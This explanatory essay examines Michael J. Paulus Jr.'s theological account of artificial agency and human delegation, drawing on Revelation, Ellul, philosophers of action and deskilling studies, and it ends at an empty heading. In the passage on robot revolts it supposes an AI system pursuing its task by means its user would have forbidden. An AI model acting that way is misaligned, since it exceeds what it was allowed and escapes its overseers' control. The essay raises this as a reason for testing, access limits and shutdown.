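# Michael J. Paulus Jr. on artificial agency and the delegation of human agency to machines

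## Who is Michael Paulus, and what does he mean by artificial agency?

Michael J. Paulus Jr. is a librarian who writes about technology from the standpoint of Christian theology. His main subject is artificial intelligence (AI), especially what happens to human agency, the capacity of people to choose goals and act on them, as machines do more of the acting. He uses "artificial agency" to mean, roughly, the capacity of human-made systems to process information and act with some independence from the people who make or use them. Paulus thinks such systems can either strengthen or diminish people, and he looks to religious texts, above all the Book of Revelation, for help in telling the difference.

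### Career and writings

Paulus came to AI through the study of ancient texts and a career in libraries and archives. In AI and Faith's 2022 profile, *A Conversation in Faith with Michael Paulus*, he said he began exploring apocalyptic literature while working on the Dead Sea Scrolls Project and studying for a Master of Divinity at Princeton Theological Seminary. He then earned a degree in library science at Rutgers University and a Doctor of Ministry, with an emphasis on science and technology, at Pittsburgh Theological Seminary. Creighton University's *Creighton names new University librarian* reports that he worked in special collections at Princeton from 2004 and in the archives of Whitman College in Washington State from 2006. In 2011 he became dean of the library at Seattle Pacific University, a Christian university, where he also became assistant provost for educational technology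 in 2016. He now leads the libraries of Creighton, a Jesuit university in Omaha, Nebraska, according to the university's *Michael Paulus, MLIS, DMin*.

At Seattle Pacific, Paulus started a blog, Digital Wisdom, with two colleagues. In *The Beginning of Digital Wisdom*, Paulus, Baker and Langford wrote that Christian tradition could help people out of "digital naiveté", and Paulus continues to criticize society's naivety about its machines throughout his later work. *AI, Faith, and the Future* (Paulus and Langford, 2022) then collected essays by Seattle Pacific faculty from several disciplines. Paulus wrote the introduction and a chapter on automation and the future of work, and co-wrote a chapter on education.

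Paulus's fullest openly available statement on agency is his public lecture of 12 April 2022, *Artificial Intelligence and the Apocalyptic Imagination: The Ends of Artificial Agency* (Paulus, 2022), where he set out the definitions and examples that the rest of his account depends on. The lecture grew into a book with the same main title (Paulus, 2023), in which he argued that artificial agency may help people create a better world. He sent the book to the publisher before OpenAI released ChatGPT, as he later pointed out in a short essay, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Hope*, where he also described generative AI as a new type of artificial agency. His most recent book, *Hope in the Library* (2026), defends libraries in a world that people are redesigning for artificial agents, as he told Hays (2026) in *Interview with Author Michael Paulus on Hope in the Library*.

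### A vacuum cleaner, a factory and a city

Paulus acknowledges in the introduction to the lecture that people disagree about what counts as AI. The term can cover any automated processing of information, including what a calculator or a thermostat does. It can also be defined so narrowly that nothing qualifies, since no machine, he wrote in 2022, can match everything human intelligence can do. In ordinary use it usually means systems that learn from data to make predictions, such as a heating system that works out the best way to warm a house from its occupants' habits. Paulus himself uses the term broadly, to mean "automated data processing by computational artifacts".

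That definition doesn't explain why anything should be called an agent. Paulus takes the word from Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, who wrote in 2014 that "smart and autonomous agents no longer need to be human" and that people are making the world friendlier to artificial agents. Paulus adds that early computers carried out logical operations that someone had specified in advance, whereas people can now program computers to program themselves, so the processing becomes self-directed to some degree. He never defines artificial agency itself in the lecture, so readers have to infer its meaning from the examples.

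His smallest example is his robot vacuum cleaner. It maps the floor, cleans it and "learns" (his quotation marks) to steer around his dog's messes. Its sensors also collect data about the inside of his house, which can reach the manufacturer and others and may compromise his privacy. The machine cannot conclude that the dog makes too much work for it and that it would perform better without the dog. Paulus calls it intelligent in a very narrow sense because it processes data efficiently to accomplish a complex task and improves as it gets more data relevant to its "vacuuming goals".

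He then considers the AI system that runs the factory that makes such vacuum cleaners, using a framework for classifying AI systems from the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation. A description of the factory system has to cover the input data, the models, the outputs, the business, social and environmental setting, and the people involved. No single component does the factory's work, and asking only whether the software is clever would leave out most of what determines the result. Paulus cites the scholar Kate Crawford, who describes AI as institutions, infrastructure and politics as much as technique.

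With the city he leaves computers behind. Early cities, in his account, depended on what he calls information agencies: institutions that organised laws for courts, accounts for markets and stories for temples. By pooling the attention and effort of many people these institutions produced "structural agency", a power to pursue shared goals across distances and generations that no individual could manage. Paulus describes the resulting city as a "semi-autonomous" system, and he places it on one line with AI as a human creation that can escape the control of its makers and that people must regularly correct. (The rise of cities is the second of the information revolutions through which he tells human history.)

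Structural agency has some independent support. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle draw on anthropology and sociology to dispute an assumption they find across decades of AI research, that agency is purely a property of an individual. If they are right, Paulus has good reason to look at the factory as well as the program. But his comparison between cities and machines supports his argument less than he thinks. A city acts through judges, merchants and priests, who can each act for reasons. Its history shows that organised people can do what none of them could do alone, but it leaves open whether an arrangement with no people in it acts at all.

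### Measuring independence, in 2019 and in 2026

Three years before the lecture, Paulus described two ways of sorting automated systems in *The Advent of Automation*, a blog post on Patheos. Both came from speakers at a summit on AI policy. Bethany Edmonds plotted a system's independence against the complexity of its decisions. A fuel warning light on a dashboard is low on both axes, and a self-driving car is high on both. AI was advancing along both axes. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, plotted autonomy against intelligence to show that it is possible to have a lot of one and little of the other. His examples were teenagers getting drunk, who have plenty of autonomy and little intelligence, and AlphaGo, the program that beat champions at the board game Go, which has the reverse.

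Unlike the wide definition of AI, these charts can distinguish the warning light from the car. They also show the difference as one of degree, which fits Paulus's usage, since he speaks of "semi-autonomous" and "autonomous" systems without drawing a line between them.

Etzioni reassured the audience that the best machine-learning systems were "narrow idiot savants" and that 99% of machine learning was human work. Paulus repeated both remarks without objection. They were fair descriptions in 2019, but neither fits the systems of late 2026. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by "time horizon", the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long human testers need for them. On METR's original chart, that length doubled every four months. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*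 (2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research were still growing fast and were getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, and some abilities were still improving exponentially. This progress is a long move along both axes of Edmonds's chart. It also makes the reassurance in the story of the dog out of date. Paulus had tied his vacuum cleaner's harmlessness to its "current technology stack", but a system that carries out a long programming task has to break a goal into steps and change them when they fail, which is the kind of planning the vacuum cleaner lacks.

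The progress is uneven. METR also set models tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Etzioni's word "savants" therefore still fits a little, though "narrow" hardly fits.

The 99% figure is harder to replace. According to Newsroom America, an earlier METR study claimed that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If the remaining human work takes as long as it did before, that would mean machines have taken over about half of the work, which is far from 1%. However, most of the evidence behind the estimate is not public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative,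 and that much of this material had several plausible readings.

Paulus's broader reason for repeating the figure is easier to defend than the figure itself. He wanted readers to notice the people behind automated systems, including those who do "ghost work", the human labour that makes machines seem to run by themselves. He also asked what would happen when machines needed less of that labour.

### Does a thermostat act?

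Greater capability, such as a longer time horizon, does not by itself turn a tool into an agent. In *Interrogating artificial agency* (January 2025), Hong Yu Wong, a philosopher at the University of Tübingen, observes that AI researchers are cautious about saying that machines think or understand, yet readily call them agents. The standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, defines the field as the study of agents that receive percepts and perform actions, without defending its use of the word "agent". Wong names Floridi among those who also assume that machines can be called agents, and Paulus takes this assumption from Floridi.

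Philosophers of action usually ask what separates something a person does, such as raising a hand in greeting, from something that happens to her, such as her hand rising because a magnetic pulse has stimulated her brain. Wong calls this the problem of action and argues that, with machines, one must first settle the problem of agenthood, which is whether the system can act at all.

There are two ways to do that, and Wong finds each insufficient alone. The architectural approach is to look inside the system for the kind of organisation that makes action possible. Candidates range from the faculty of reason to central control over the body's parts to the self-maintenance of living things, whose goals are their own because their survival depends on meeting them. This approach risks chauvinism, or ruling out a design only because it is unfamiliar. The behavioural approach is to observe the system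 from outside and judge whether its conduct makes sense only if one credits it with beliefs and desires. This risks attributing too much, since people see agency even in geometric shapes moving on a screen.

The thermostat is one of Wong's own examples, borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. To understand a thermostat, one needs to know what its designer built it to do, and adding that it wants the room to be warm explains nothing more. By that standard, Paulus's wide definition describes automation but does not explain agency. The vacuum cleaner is not a much better example of agency. It avoids the dog's messes because it has learned to, unlike a vacuum cleaner that swerves because of a jammed wheel, but Wong warns that this contrast does not show that the learned behaviour is active in any substantial sense.

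Whether large language models are agents is harder to decide. People in one experiment judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, against 67% for actual humans, and training by reward might give a model something like goals. Wong remained unconvinced, partly because the models of the time did poorly on abstraction puzzles and partly because nobody understood how their inner workings produced their behavior. The models that METR tested in 2026 are far stronger, so the first reason is now much weaker, but better scores do not remove the second. Wong still wants to leave open the possibility that machines can act, perhaps in ways quite unlike animals.

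Paulus could give a partial reply, though he never does. He is interested in what people hand over to automated systems and how those systems then affect their lives, and for that purpose it may be enough that a machine acts on someone's behalf. Wong discusses a similar view, that digital agency is parasitic on human agency, and answers that borrowed agency would still be agency and would still need to be explained. Maud van Lier, writing against Floridi, would restrict the word "agent" to entities that things can be "up to", which would exclude a thermostat.

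Paulus could use "artificial agency" more narrowly without losing much. He could draw on ideas he already uses: self-directed processing, the comparison between a thermostat and a learning heating system, and Edmonds's two axes. If he reserved the term for systems that are high on both axes, it would exclude the thermostat but still cover current AI agents. Wong would still object that a scale of independence assumes there is an agent to be independent. But the narrower usage would strengthen Paulus's own argument, because a warning about handing agency to machines has little point if it applies equally to a thermostat.

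Paulus attributes very little mental life to machines. In the lecture and the shorter pieces, he neither ascribes consciousness to them nor argues that they lack it. He mentions the vacuum cleaner's goals but never says whether they belong to the machine or only to its makers. He writes that autonomous agents may be "condemned" as agents of counter-creation or "glorified" as agents of new creation, the renewal of the world for which Christians hope. He applies this judgment to technologies in general, and it concerns the part a technology plays in a just or an unjust society, so it does not amount to a claim that a machine can be guilty.

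Paulus does not say whether an artificial system could come to have aims of its own, or where agency begins in the range from a thermostat to a city. These omissions matter little when the example is a vacuum cleaner, but they matter more once a person can give a machine a long piece of skilled work. Such work involves many small decisions that the person never sees, and Paulus offers no test for whether those decisions are the acts of the user, the maker or the machine.

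## What does he think people lose by handing judgment to machines?

Paulus can leave that question open because he worries mainly about the people who delegate. He thinks that people who let a machine make a decision or do a task they would otherwise answer for may lose some of their ability to make decisions. He supports this with a history of the human species, arguing that three "information revolutions" each gave people a new ability and that a fourth, the automation of information, now puts all of those abilities at risk.

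### Eden and the capacity to pay attention

In Paulus's account, the first revolution came with Homo sapiens, between 200,000 and 60,000 years ago. Toolmaking was already about three million years old, but people now also made art, schedules and multi-part weapons, which he takes as evidence of abstract thought and language. They could step back from information instead of merely reacting to it, a capacity he calls reflective attention. It let them imagine alternatives to what was in front of them, plan for the future and tell stories, including false ones.

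The historian Yuval Noah Harari calls this change the "Tree of Knowledge mutation", and Paulus pairs it with the story of Eden. In Genesis, God lets the first humans eat from every tree but one. A serpent draws them into a debate about God's instructions, they begin to see the ban as optional, and they eat. They gain knowledge, as the serpent promised, but also become afraid of God and have to leave the garden. Paulus writes that people now need wisdom to distinguish what they can do from what they may do. He finds in the legend an acknowledgement that "human intelligence should not be autonomous", but he doesn't conclude that the first humans should have stayed ignorant.

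Paulus describes the original gain as a "dis-automatization". He calls its reversal "re-automatization", in which people lose reflective attention and fall back into automatic behaviour. He blames "attention merchants", companies that use AI to compete for people's attention and then sell it. In *9.5 Theses about Technology* (2019), a post on Patheos, he had already called managing attention the greatest challenge facing individuals and cultures.

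To explain how the loss could happen, he draws on James Williams, a former Google strategist whose book *Stand out of our Light* (2018) describes three levels of distraction. Functional distraction keeps people from doing what they want to do, as when someone picks up a phone to answer a message and watches videos for an hour. Existential distraction keeps people, over a longer time, from being who they want to be. The deepest level weakens the capacities people need to have goals of their own, such as reflection, imagination and reasoning. Someone who loses an hour to videos still knows what she meant to do, but at the deepest level she may have no goal to compare her behaviour with.

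Williams is more useful to Paulus on distraction than on delegation, because Williams writes about attention that people never meant to give away. A doctor who accepts a computer's diagnosis, by contrast, may be concentrating hard and have good reasons for handing over the judgment.

### Babel and the library

The second revolution followed the beginnings of agriculture some 12,000 years ago. Cities brought security and specialised work, but also inequality and disease, and their institutions gave people structural agency. Paulus finds both the benefits and the harms of cities in Genesis. Cain founds the first city after murdering his brother, but Paulus also sees the city as fulfilling God's command to fill the earth, and he notes that music and metalworking come from Cain's descendants.

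At Babel, migrants build a city with a tower that reaches toward heaven, and God confuses their language so they can no longer work together. Paulus reads the story as a criticism of "self-serving or imperial autonomy" and denies that it condemns cities or technology as such. The name alludes to Babylon, the seat of an empire, and the biblical scholar Walter Brueggemann, whom he cites, finds a "fortress mentality" in the builders. The wording of Genesis supports Paulus's reading, because the builders state their motives: they want to make a name for themselves and to avoid scattering across the earth. On this reading, they could have built the same tower for a better purpose.

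Paulus thinks automated systems can become oppressive, as Babel did. He relies on *Re-Engineering Humanity* (2018), by the legal scholar Brett Frischmann and the philosopher Evan Selinger. They argue that humans differ from other species because they can imagine and engineer themselves and their surroundings, and that what they engineer can then control and condition them. In *Human Futures*, another Patheos post, Paulus summarises their case that technology may make people passive, ignorant, less responsible and too much like their own artefacts. This concern is closer to delegation than Williams's is, since a person can become passive in this way while paying full attention.

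Frischmann and Selinger hold people wholly responsible for what they build and for how they respond to it. This view suits Paulus, who wants people to reform their technology and sees little use in simply resisting it. He contrasts them with the theologian Jacob Shatzer, in whose account technology overwhelms people almost like a demon.

Writing, the third revolution, began some 5,000 years ago, and cities had libraries by the second millennium BCE. Paulus calls the library a technology for "knowledge augmentation". Librarians preserve what a culture knows, select the texts that deserve attention and help people find them. The threat to this gain is a social and technological environment that can "amplify and automate deceptions and distractions". Paulus does not pair writing with a story of disobedience. In Revelation, John is told to record his visions in a scroll, and John's Gospel ends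 with the remark that the world could not hold all the books that might be written about Jesus. Paulus concludes from that ending that it is important to choose what to write down and read.

The weak point in this history is that reflective attention, as Paulus tells it, emerged over tens of thousands of years of human evolution, and no phone or chatbot can reverse that in a few decades. But people can quickly lose the habit of using a capacity they still have. That loss would be serious enough for his argument, and researchers can measure it. The history explains why the loss would matter, but Paulus needs other evidence that it is happening.

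### Amazon's promises and its warehouses

His main modern example is Amazon. In Las Vegas in 2019, the company held re:MARS, its first public event on machine learning, automation, robotics and space. Jeff Bezos, then its chief executive, said the world was at the beginning of "a golden age of AI". One of his senior executives spoke of exploring space and curing cancer, and Amazon showed off warehouse robots, delivery drones and the latest abilities of Alexa, its voice assistant. When the pandemic came, Amazon cancelled the 2020 event and nearly doubled its human workforce to do work its machines couldn't do.

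Paulus contrasts these promises with a June 2021 *New York Times* investigation of JFK8, an Amazon warehouse in New York. According to the reprint in the Times Free Press, Amazon managed people largely through metrics, apps and chatbots, and employees often had to act as their own caseworkers. The system was already strained before the pandemic, and during it Amazon fired some workers by mistake and left others with stalled benefits. Turnover was about 150% a year, according to Axios' *Amazon's relentless worker churn* (2021), equivalent to replacing the entire hourly workforce every eight months.

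The Amazon case is a good example of an organisation that has become bad at correcting itself. A manager who dismisses someone face to face may notice that the records are wrong, and the worker can argue. Amazon had removed much of that contact. But the case is weak evidence about attention. The workers lost jobs and benefits, which is different from losing the capacity to reflect, and Paulus gives no evidence that their managers lost that capacity either. Metrics and apps also count as AI only under his very wide definition. A company that hired around 350,000 people in one year might have mismanaged many of them with older tools.

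### Why he does not dwell on a robot revolt

Nothing that happened at JFK8 required a hostile machine, and Paulus reads even the classic story of a robot revolt as mainly about people. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, first performed in 1921, introduced the word "robot". In it, the director of a robot factory hopes to free everyone from work and turn humanity into a "worldwide aristocracy". By the time the robots destroy humankind, people have stopped creating things and even having children. In a 2019 post on Patheos, Paulus also puts the human decline before the rebellion. He quotes Čapek's complaint that a product of the human brain had "escaped from the control of human hands". Čapek meant industrial mass production, which nobody could stop because so many people depended on it for their living.

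Paulus is harsher about *Do You Trust This Computer?*, a 2018 documentary that shows a Terminator's foot crushing a human skull and closes with Elon Musk's warning that people must merge with AI or fall behind. In *AI and the Apocalyptic Imagination*, a 2018 post on Patheos, he objects that the film shifts from discussing what people do with AI, such as spreading disinformation on Facebook, to treating AI as a godlike force with its own purposes. He quotes a reviewer who thought the film-makers wanted "paralysis by fear", which would leave viewers about as passive as the idle humans in Čapek's play.

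Paulus hardly addresses the separate question of whether AI might act against people. In the lecture he reports the warnings that Stephen Hawking and Musk gave in 2014, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's surprise at them, before turning to the example of his vacuum cleaner. The risk can be real even if films about it are lurid. A system can act against its user's wishes without hating anyone. It only has to pursue its task by means the user would have forbidden, and a system that works for hours without supervision has many chances to do so. This could harm even a very reflective user, so good habits of attention are not enough. Someone also has to test the system, limit what it can reach and be able to shut it off. Paulus underrates this danger, although there is a hint of it in his own main case, since presumably nobody at Amazon wanted the mistaken firings.

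The loss he does fear would make such systems more dangerous, because people need judgment to notice when a system is going wrong and stop it. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they wrongly believed was a new AI product. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The experimenters made 12 of the 40 test suggestions wrong, far more than a clinical system would, so hospitals should not expect errors on this scale. Still, many of the radiologists followed bad advice that they had the training to reject.

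### Do people get worse at what they delegate?

To find out whether people have lost an ability, and not just followed bad advice in the moment, researchers have to take the machine away and see how people manage without it. Several teams published such studies in 2025 and 2026, but Paulus does not cite them.

Doctors use colonoscopy to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared the examinations that 19 very experienced doctors did without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and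 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop was still associated with AI after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The study was observational, and AI was not the only thing that changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the heavier workload could explain the fall in detection. He also doubted that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and wondered whether they had only changed their habits. Even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations,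 which is below their old unaided rate. That difference could be chance, and it is consistent with either a busier clinic or a loss of vigilance.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm rose from 31.9% before AI to 39.5% with it, and was 36.3% afterwards. Among the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% in the same three phases. Neither group was significantly worse at the end than at the start. The trial could still have missed a modest loss, because three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and ordinary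 learning over two years may have hidden some decline.

The two results can both be right. The Polish doctors did their unaided examinations while still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once the AI is gone. If so, the Polish doctors had become less attentive but had not lost their skill. Inattention is closer than lost skill to what Paulus means by automatic behaviour, and it is also easier to correct.

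Spotting polyps is a narrow task, but Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested reasoning in three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the second, which corrected a flaw in how the first selected participants, everyone began with three easy fraction problems. One group then worked through 11 more with GPT-5 available in a sidebar, while the other worked without AI. The researchers then removed the AI and gave both groups the same three final problems. The group that had used AI solved 71% of them, against 77% for the other. It also skipped more problems, 10% against 7%, but that gap could be chance. Both gaps were clearer in the third experiment, on reading comprehension, where the AI group solved 76% against 89% and skipped 8% against 1%.

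The skipped problems bear most directly on Paulus's claim. Participants in the fraction experiments knew that a wrong answer carried no penalty, so anyone who skipped had chosen not to try. But giving up on a fraction problem is far from losing the ability to choose one's goals, which is the loss at Williams's deepest level. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes and the test followed immediately, so the experiments don't show whether the effect would last until the next day.

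Results also varied with how people used the AI. In the second experiment, 61% of those who had it said they mainly asked for answers, and this group solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about as many as the group without AI. Participants chose how to use it, so the difference in scores may come from differences between the people themselves.

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviewed this and other research and found that AI's effects on unaided ability range from clearly negative to clearly positive, apparently depending on whether the person or the AI does the thinking. In one trial with about a thousand high-school students, those who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later scored 17% lower on an exam than those who practised without AI. Students who used a version that gave hints instead of solutions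 showed no detectable loss. Fan warns against concluding that AI is eroding skills across society, because the studies that measure ability are small and the large records of AI use do not measure it. If the pattern holds, Paulus is right to worry about what people stop doing for themselves, but using AI does not have to make them stop.

Fan also distinguishes people who already have a skill from those still acquiring it. Paulus speaks of humanity losing what it has gained, which fits an experienced doctor who becomes less vigilant. But most of the controlled studies concern students and novices, who may never build the ability. "Re-automatization" is the wrong word for that, because a student who has never learned to work through a hard problem has no such habit to lose.

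## What does he think human agency and work are for?

Paulus thinks the purpose of human agency is to take part in new creation, which Christians believe God has already begun and will one day complete. People do this largely through their work. Losing agency matters more if it has this purpose. Paulus also hopes, more tentatively, that machines can take part in new creation.

### Where three kinds of agency meet

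In his *Human Futures* post on Patheos, Paulus describes humans as apparently the only species in which "natural, human, and divine agency intersect". Elsewhere in his writing, he comes closest to explaining this in *Forms of Creation*, also on Patheos, which draws on the twelfth-century theologian Hugh of St. Victor. According to that post, Hugh distinguished the work of God, nature and the artificer, and found all three at the start of Genesis, where God creates, the earth brings forth, and the first humans sew themselves aprons.

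Adam and Eve sew the aprons out of shame, just after eating the forbidden fruit. That makes the aprons an odd example of making things as a noble calling, but it fits Hugh's view of human work. In his short essay on AI and hope, Paulus explains that Hugh thought human work was flawed and often deformed what God had formed. For Hugh, the remedy was a further work of God, in Christ, that turns both natural and artificial things into something new.

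Paulus thinks human nature is still changing, and he criticises Jacob Shatzer and the Southern Baptist Convention's statement on AI for assuming that it is fixed. He writes that natural selection still shapes people, but that culture and technology now shape them more. He also quotes the first letter of John, which says that what people will be "has not yet been revealed". Given this view, he cannot object to a technology merely because it changes what people are. He needs an account of what they should become, which he finds at the end of the Bible.

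### Two views of the city

Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist and Protestant thinker, read the same ending and drew nearly the opposite conclusion. In the late 1940s he began two companion books, one on modern technology and one on the city in the Bible. The first, *The Technological Society*, is about "technique", his term for every rational method people use for efficiency, in any field. He thought technique had become independent of the people who use it. He compared a person to a token in a slot machine, which starts the operation without taking part in it.

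In the second, *The Meaning of the City*, Ellul traced the trouble to Cain, who, on his reading, built the first city because he had refused God's protection. Ellul wrote of Cain, "For God's Eden he substitutes his own" (quoted in *Elluls City in Scripture and Poetry*, 2018). Ellul called the city a "counter-creation" that nobody could reform. He believed God would replace it at the end of time, without human help and with "no continuity" between the old city and the new.

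In a 2019 Patheos post, *The Meaning of the City*, Paulus calls Ellul's book of the same name both stimulating and unsatisfying. He admires Ellul's description of the city as a system with purposes of its own, and compares the city to an ancient form of AI. He mainly objects that Ellul is too sceptical of God. Paulus argues that if the city is stronger than the people who build it, God is stronger still, and can work through the city and its builders to transform it.

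That objection does not address part of Ellul's point. Ellul accepted that God could overcome the city, since he expected God to destroy and replace it, but he doubted that God would keep anything people had built. An appeal to God's power cannot settle that doubt, so the dispute depends on what Revelation promises.

In *From the City to the Cloud*, Paulus (2019) contrasts Ellul's view of the city with that of Charles Williams, a theologian who affirmed technology. Williams was a writer and an editor at Oxford University Press who belonged to the same literary circle as C. S. Lewis and J. R. R. Tolkien. He distinguished a "Way of Rejection", which renounces all images of God, from a "Way of Affirmation", which approaches God through them. London was one of his images. He thought God had ordained the city for human transformation, and that people could share in God's creative work through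 technological work. Williams died in 1945, before Ellul began either book, so Paulus is comparing views that the two men never debated. Wells (2017) supports Paulus's view that Williams was unusual, finding that his utopian vision of urban life set him apart from Lewis and Tolkien.

Williams could be severe about actual institutions. His 1942 radio play *The Three Temptations*, which Paulus discusses in *A Tale of Three Cities, Part III* (Patheos), connects the temptations of Jesus with the palace, the Roman governor's headquarters and the temple. The men who run these institutions have Jesus killed to protect what they have. Judas, whom Williams also calls Everyman, settles for silver, a house in Galilee, a Roman title and a place at temple services. Williams affirmed the city but condemned much of what went on in it, and Paulus reads Revelation the same way.

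### Babylon and New Jerusalem

Revelation is a letter to seven churches in the Roman province of Asia, now western Turkey. Its author, John, describes two cities. One of them, Babylon, stands for Rome, and in the 2022 lecture Paulus finds three charges against it. Rome prospered by exploiting workers, its peace depended on killing and enslaving people, and the belief that it would last for ever was false. John calls the deception that held the empire together "sorcery". Paulus extends the charges to any system that seduces people with comfort, exploits others and treats its own survival as the highest good.

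When Babylon falls in Revelation, the celebration is mixed with grief. No one plays music, practices a trade, grinds grain or marries there anymore. Paulus takes these activities to be good things that the empire had entangled in its crimes and that now need another city where they can continue.

New Jerusalem comes down from heaven to earth. Paulus told AI and Faith that the city is some 1,500 miles along each side. It is made of earthly materials, and a river runs through it and feeds the tree of life, whose leaves heal the nations. People bring into it "the glory and the honor of the nations". Paulus relies here on the biblical scholar Brian Blount, who insists that John describes a tangible, measurable city and that "the old will remain a constituent part of the new". This is Paulus's real answer to Ellul, and it is a good one, because the nations would have nothing to bring if nothing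 human survived.

The text also supports Ellul's reading, since the city comes from God and nobody on earth builds it. The two readings are compatible if God builds the city and people furnish it, but human work then has a smaller part than Paulus sometimes implies.

Paulus also follows David deSilva, another biblical scholar, in treating the two cities as alternative ways of organising society that exist side by side, rather than simply one after the other. John announces New Jerusalem long before he describes it, and declares Babylon fallen before he shows it falling. Every actual city contains something of both. John's readers therefore have the present task of recognising what is Babylonian in the places where they live and doing work that belongs to New Jerusalem. DeSilva stresses that John never encourages them to use violence.

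### From glassmakers to artificial agents

Paulus then argues that artificial agents might belong in New Jerusalem. He reasons that God renews the old world, so some of what people make can last. The nations bring their glory into the city, and skilled trades such as metalworking, glassmaking and perfume-making were essential to ancient cities, so he finds it "easy to imagine" some technology among the gifts. Technologies that deform people will perish with Babylon, but others may last permanently. Autonomous artificial agents are among the newest and most complex technologies, so they too may be "glorified" instead of condemned.

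The weakest step in Paulus's argument is the one from crafts to autonomous machines. A glassmaker who brings a bowl into New Jerusalem brings something she has made, and the honour is partly hers. If a machine makes bowls by itself, she may have nothing to bring. By Paulus's own summary, John mourns the loss of people playing, working, grinding and marrying in Babylon. If machines did all the grinding, New Jerusalem would have plenty of flour but would lack one of the human activities whose loss John mourns.

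Revelation describes a human-made object that seems to act, though Paulus doesn't discuss it in the lecture. In chapter 13, people make an image of a beast. The image receives breath, speaks, and has those who refuse to worship it killed. John condemns it for serving a tyrant, so the passage doesn't show that every such object must be evil. But the image is a closer precedent for an autonomous machine than a glass bowl is, and Revelation clearly associates it with Babylon.

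Paulus could make a better case from New Jerusalem itself. He already treats cities as semi-autonomous systems, and John gives this one a permanent place in the renewed world. But New Jerusalem is full of people, so while it shows that God can redeem a human system, it doesn't settle whether a machine could belong there as an agent in its own right.

His wording has become more cautious over time. In the 2019 post about Ellul, he wrote that artificial forms of agency, including autonomous systems, "are participating in new creation". In the 2022 lecture, he said that they "may" do so. In his short 2024 essay, he wrote that "we may hope" that AI's power "may participate", provided it is connected with the work of a greater agent. He had already spoken of uniting artificial agency with God's in 2019, so only the double hedge is new. His basic view has not changed, and the notes to his podcast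 interview, Science and Spirituality for the Curious' *Will AI and Spirituality Co-Evolve?*, still describe him as "fundamentally optimistic" and place him on a middle course between dystopia and utopia.

### A vocation for persons only

A Vatican research group of North American theologians, philosophers and ethicists would reject the idea of a machine as an agent of new creation. The group's second book, *Reclaiming Human Agency in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Scherz and Green, 2025), defines responsible agency as voluntary action that a person chooses freely, with reason, in pursuit of human goods. It grounds this agency in the belief that God made people in his image, with an intellect that can recognise the good and a will that can choose it. Someone in a coma keeps the full dignity of a person, because dignity comes from human nature, not from performance. By the same reasoning,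 a machine cannot acquire that dignity by outperforming people.

The group shares much of Paulus's outlook. It treats technology as part of humanity's care for the earth and describes creative work as a calling to assist God's "redemptive plan". It also explains how divine and human agency can coexist without one displacing the other, a point Paulus needs but leaves vague. In its view, God gives creatures real power to cause things, so more power for God does not mean less for them.

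But Scherz and Green rank making things below acting well. They follow Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian, who held that having a skill does not ensure that a person will use it well. Someone with medical skill can poison as well as heal. To use a skill well, a person has to want the right ends, and they argue that an AI system cannot want anything. Its developers fix its ends, so it cannot choose a different task or refuse the one it has. They also argue that it has no inner awareness of what its words and actions mean, citing John Searle's thought experiment about a man in a sealed room who answers questions in Chinese by looking up the characters, without understanding any of them.

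The argument about ends is weaker now that developers train models to refuse some tasks. The group could reply that these refusals come from the developers, but it also stresses how much upbringing shapes people, so an outside origin cannot be enough to disqualify the refusals. Its doubts about whether language models could handle abstract ideas or causes also look dated, given the long research tasks that METR's evaluators now set them. The argument about awareness holds up better because it never depended on how well models perform. That also makes it hard to test, and philosophers still dispute what Searle's Chinese room thought experiment proves.

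Paulus could adopt the group's view of AI as a tool for looking after creation without giving up much. He could say that artificial agents may enter New Jerusalem as the works of people, as glass and music might. He would then keep his hope for technology and drop the claim he can least support.

### Made to work

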